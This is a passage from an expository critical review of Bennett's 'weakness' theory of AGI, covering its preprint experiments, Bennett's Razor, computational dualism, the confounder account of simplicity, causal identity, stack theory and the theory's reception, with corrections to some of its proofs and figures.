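The difficulty with the two-bit task in the 2021 theory also arises here. Bennett says the language contains every logical expression about the eight bits. The weakest expression that fits the examples would then rule out only the wrong completions of the strings already seen. It would allow both values of the missing bit everywhere else, so it could never recover exactly the right 16 strings. Since the weakest model succeeded in up to 68% of trials, the program must have searched a narrower set of candidates, and that restriction contributed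 to the result.

The experiment therefore compares two ways of choosing among rules in one very small language. It does not test Kolmogorov complexity or AIXI, and it involves no neural networks or larger tasks.

### What the preprint left open

Bennett acknowledges that finding the weakest model may be impractical. With |V| tests in the vocabulary, the search may have to cover as many as 2^|V| statements, which is about a million for 20 tests and about 10^15 for 50. A small vocabulary makes the search manageable but may lack the tests that a task requires. In the November version Bennett measures what an agent can gain from a given vocabulary by the "utility of intelligence":

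ε = max over models m of ( w(m) − |D| )

Here w(m) is the weakness of a model and |D| is the number of correct decisions in the task. Suppose an agent that has to copy two bits, as in the preprint's example, has seen two of the four correct decisions. The weakest model allows all four, so ε = 4 − 2 = 2. Once the agent has seen all four, ε = 0, because a list of them works as well as the rule. ε is also 0 if the vocabulary has no tests that can express the pattern. Bennett defines a superintelligence as an AGI whose vocabulary makes ε as large as possible, so it differs from other AGIs only in its vocabulary.

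Bennett leaves two other problems to later work. To build a set of examples, an agent must know which of its decisions led to success, and assigning that credit is difficult. The agent also needs preferences to judge success by, and he thinks these would have to resemble human drives such as hunger if the agent is to cooperate with people.

In the preprint, Bennett also disputes the view that AI needs only larger models and more data. He grants that a neural network can learn any task with enough scale, but objects that many functions fit the same data and that ordinary training does not look for the weakest one. He thinks this is why networks need so much data. He proposes training one network to recognise correct decisions, making that network as weak as possible, and using it to train a second network that produces decisions. He announced a paper with an implementation, but in 2023 he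 still listed ways to maximise weakness in neural networks as future research. The recent successes of large models do not refute his claim, which is about how much data they need, but his arithmetic trials do not support it either because they involved no network.

### From a universal prior to Bennett's Razor

The preprint's emphasis changed during 2022. In the abstract of version 5, from August, Bennett offers a computable alternative to AIXI and its "universal prior", the weights an agent gives to hypotheses before it sees any data. His main caveat is that general intelligence takes so much computation that practical tasks also require built-in assumptions about their domain. By version 7, in November, he was using weakness as a "proxy for intelligence" and disputing the link between intelligence and compression, on the condition that cognition is enactive.

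The next paper, *The Optimal Choice of Hypothesis Is the Weakest, Not the Shortest* (Bennett, 2023), mostly restates the same results more briefly and clearly. It keeps the preprint's situations, decisions and models, and reports the same trials. It states explicitly that the proof assumes all tasks are equally likely. Under that assumption, no other way of choosing models can do at least as well as weakness on every pair of child and parent tasks and better on at least one. A method designed for particular tasks may still do better on those tasks.

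The paper also repairs the definition of a model. The November preprint required that a model allow only statements made up of tests found in the correct decisions. That condition would have disqualified {j, k} in Bennett's example, since {j, k} allows statements containing f and h, which appear in neither correct decision. The 2023 definition drops the condition and requires only that a model yield the correct decisions in the given situations.

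Bennett condenses the theory into a principle he calls "Bennett's Razor": "Explanations should be no more specific than necessary." He contrasts it with Ockham's razor using the sentence "all things are blue crabs", which is simple but rules out almost everything. He also conjectures that language models make things up because their training does not maximise weakness, but the paper does not test this.

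### The limits of intelligent software

In *Computational Dualism and Objective Superintelligence*, Bennett (2023) examines the idea of intelligent software. A program's behavior depends on the hardware that interprets it, so a claim about the program alone leaves out part of what causes that behavior. Bennett calls this mistake "computational dualism", after Descartes's separation of mind and body. His main example is AIXI, which Jan Leike and Marcus Hutter had shown to be optimal only relative to the choice of machine that runs the programs.

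The underlying structure is the same as in the preprint, but most of the names are new. Situations become inputs, decisions become outputs and models become policies. Bennett uses the term "abstraction layer" for the part of the environment that a vocabulary can describe. He also corrects the preprint's formula for the utility of intelligence by replacing "arg max", which returns a model, with "max", which returns a number.

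The paper uses this measure to define an upper bound on intelligence. An agent reaches the bound by choosing the vocabulary with the highest utility for a task and then the weakest correct policy. Utility is greatest when the vocabulary contains every possible test, but no finite machine can have such a vocabulary. Bennett infers that AGI "will be safer, but more limited, than has been theorised". It does follow that AGI will be more limited, if the comparison is with an agent that has no physical limits. But the argument doesn't show that AGI will be safer, because the paper doesn't estimate how close a real machine could get to the bound, and a machine well below it could still be far more capable than people. The measure is also imperfect because, as Bennett notes, beyond a certain point a larger vocabulary can raise utility without changing which policies are weakest.

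### Why simple explanations often work

Short explanations often generalise well, which needs explaining if brevity does not cause generalisation. In *Is Complexity an Illusion?*, Bennett (2024) proposes that weakness is a confounder, a common cause that makes brevity and generalisation appear directly related. Weak rules generalise, and people and evolution tend to give them short descriptions.

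Bennett first considers a vocabulary with a separate test for every set of states. Any rule can then be expressed as a single test, so all rules are equally short and length cannot help in choosing between them. A real body or computer has only finitely many tests, so it cannot have one for every set of states. Bennett shows that in some finite vocabularies weaker statements have shorter forms, so length predicts generalisation. He then argues that such vocabularies should be common, because programmers design languages to be versatile and natural selection favours organisms that adapt. Both processes should therefore tend to produce vocabularies in which widely useful rules are short.

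The explanation is plausible, but the mathematics shows only that suitable vocabularies exist. The paper argues informally that computers and organisms actually have them, and it offers no measurements.

The first step also has Proposition 4's counting problem. Suppose an environment has four states, test a is true in states 1, 2 and 4, and test b is true in states 1, 3 and 4. The statement {a, b} is then true in states 1 and 4. If every possible test is available, a single test f is also true in exactly those two states. Bennett's proof treats {a, b} and {f} as having the same extension, which would mean that exactly the same statements contain them. By his definition they do not, because {f} does not contain a or b. {a, b} is contained in 124 statements and {f} in 248, so the shorter statement is also the weaker one. The proof works if weakness is instead measured by the number of states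 in which a statement is true, since both statements are true in two.

The paper also misstates the old experiment's results as a "110 - 500% improvement". The weakest model's success rate was 110% to 500% of the shortest model's, so the improvement was 10% to 400%. Bennett's 2025 survey repeats the error.

### Causes, bodies and consciousness

From 2023, Bennett also extended the theory to causal learning and consciousness. Bennett's 2025 survey defines AGI as a system that adapts at least as generally as a human scientist, which revives the goal of the 2021 paper. It sorts ways of improving AI into "scale-maxing", which maximises resources, "simp-maxing", which maximises simplicity, and "w-maxing", which maximises weakness. Bennett considers the last two compatible, since a good vocabulary will give weak rules simple forms. W-maxing now also covers hardware. Living things adapt at the level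 of cells and organs as well as whole bodies, and Bennett thinks machines would use less data and energy if they delegated control in the same way. The survey reports no new experiment.

The doctoral thesis *How to Build Conscious Machines* (Bennett, 2025) applies the theory to consciousness and describes bodies and computers as stacks of abstraction layers. This framework is now called stack theory, a term also listed in the keywords of *Spacetime Bounds on Consciousness* (Bennett, 2026).

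*Why is anything conscious?* (Bennett, Welsh and Ciaunica, 2024) gives a short summary of the current definitions and cites the thesis as the main reference for them. The March 2026 version keeps inputs, outputs, policies and weakness, and calls the states in which a statement is true its "truth set". This separates the two ways of counting that the earlier proofs confused, although weakness still counts statements. The paper also cites further proofs and experiments, many from the thesis and a 2026 workshop on machine consciousness.

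The addition most relevant to the early theory is an account of how an agent learns causes. Suppose Bob has only ever seen Alice wear a raincoat when it rains. Bob might conclude that forcing Alice into a raincoat will make it rain. To avoid this mistake, Bob needs to distinguish "Alice is wearing a raincoat" from "Alice is wearing a raincoat because of Bob". Bennett and colleagues call the tests that mark the difference a "causal identity". They prove that if all the cases in which Bob intervened share a distinguishing feature, an agent that prefers weak policies will learn the smallest set of tests that separates those cases from the ones Bob only observed.

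This partly solves the problem of two bits that always agree in the examples, where weakness alone could not identify the cause. But the agent's vocabulary must already contain tests that distinguish interventions from observations, and the agent must have a reason to care about the difference.

### Reception

A profile of Bennett on the website Organism Earth mentions best paper awards at the 2023 and 2024 AGI conferences and coverage in Newsweek and Quillette. Evidence that other researchers have tested or used the theory is much harder to find. The figures in the 2023 and 2024 papers and the 2025 survey all come from the 2022 trials, and there is no prominent replication by an outside group. The survey describes Hyperon, an AGI architecture led by Ben Goertzel, as a versatile platform that can absorb new technology, but does not report that Hyperon chooses hypotheses by weakness.
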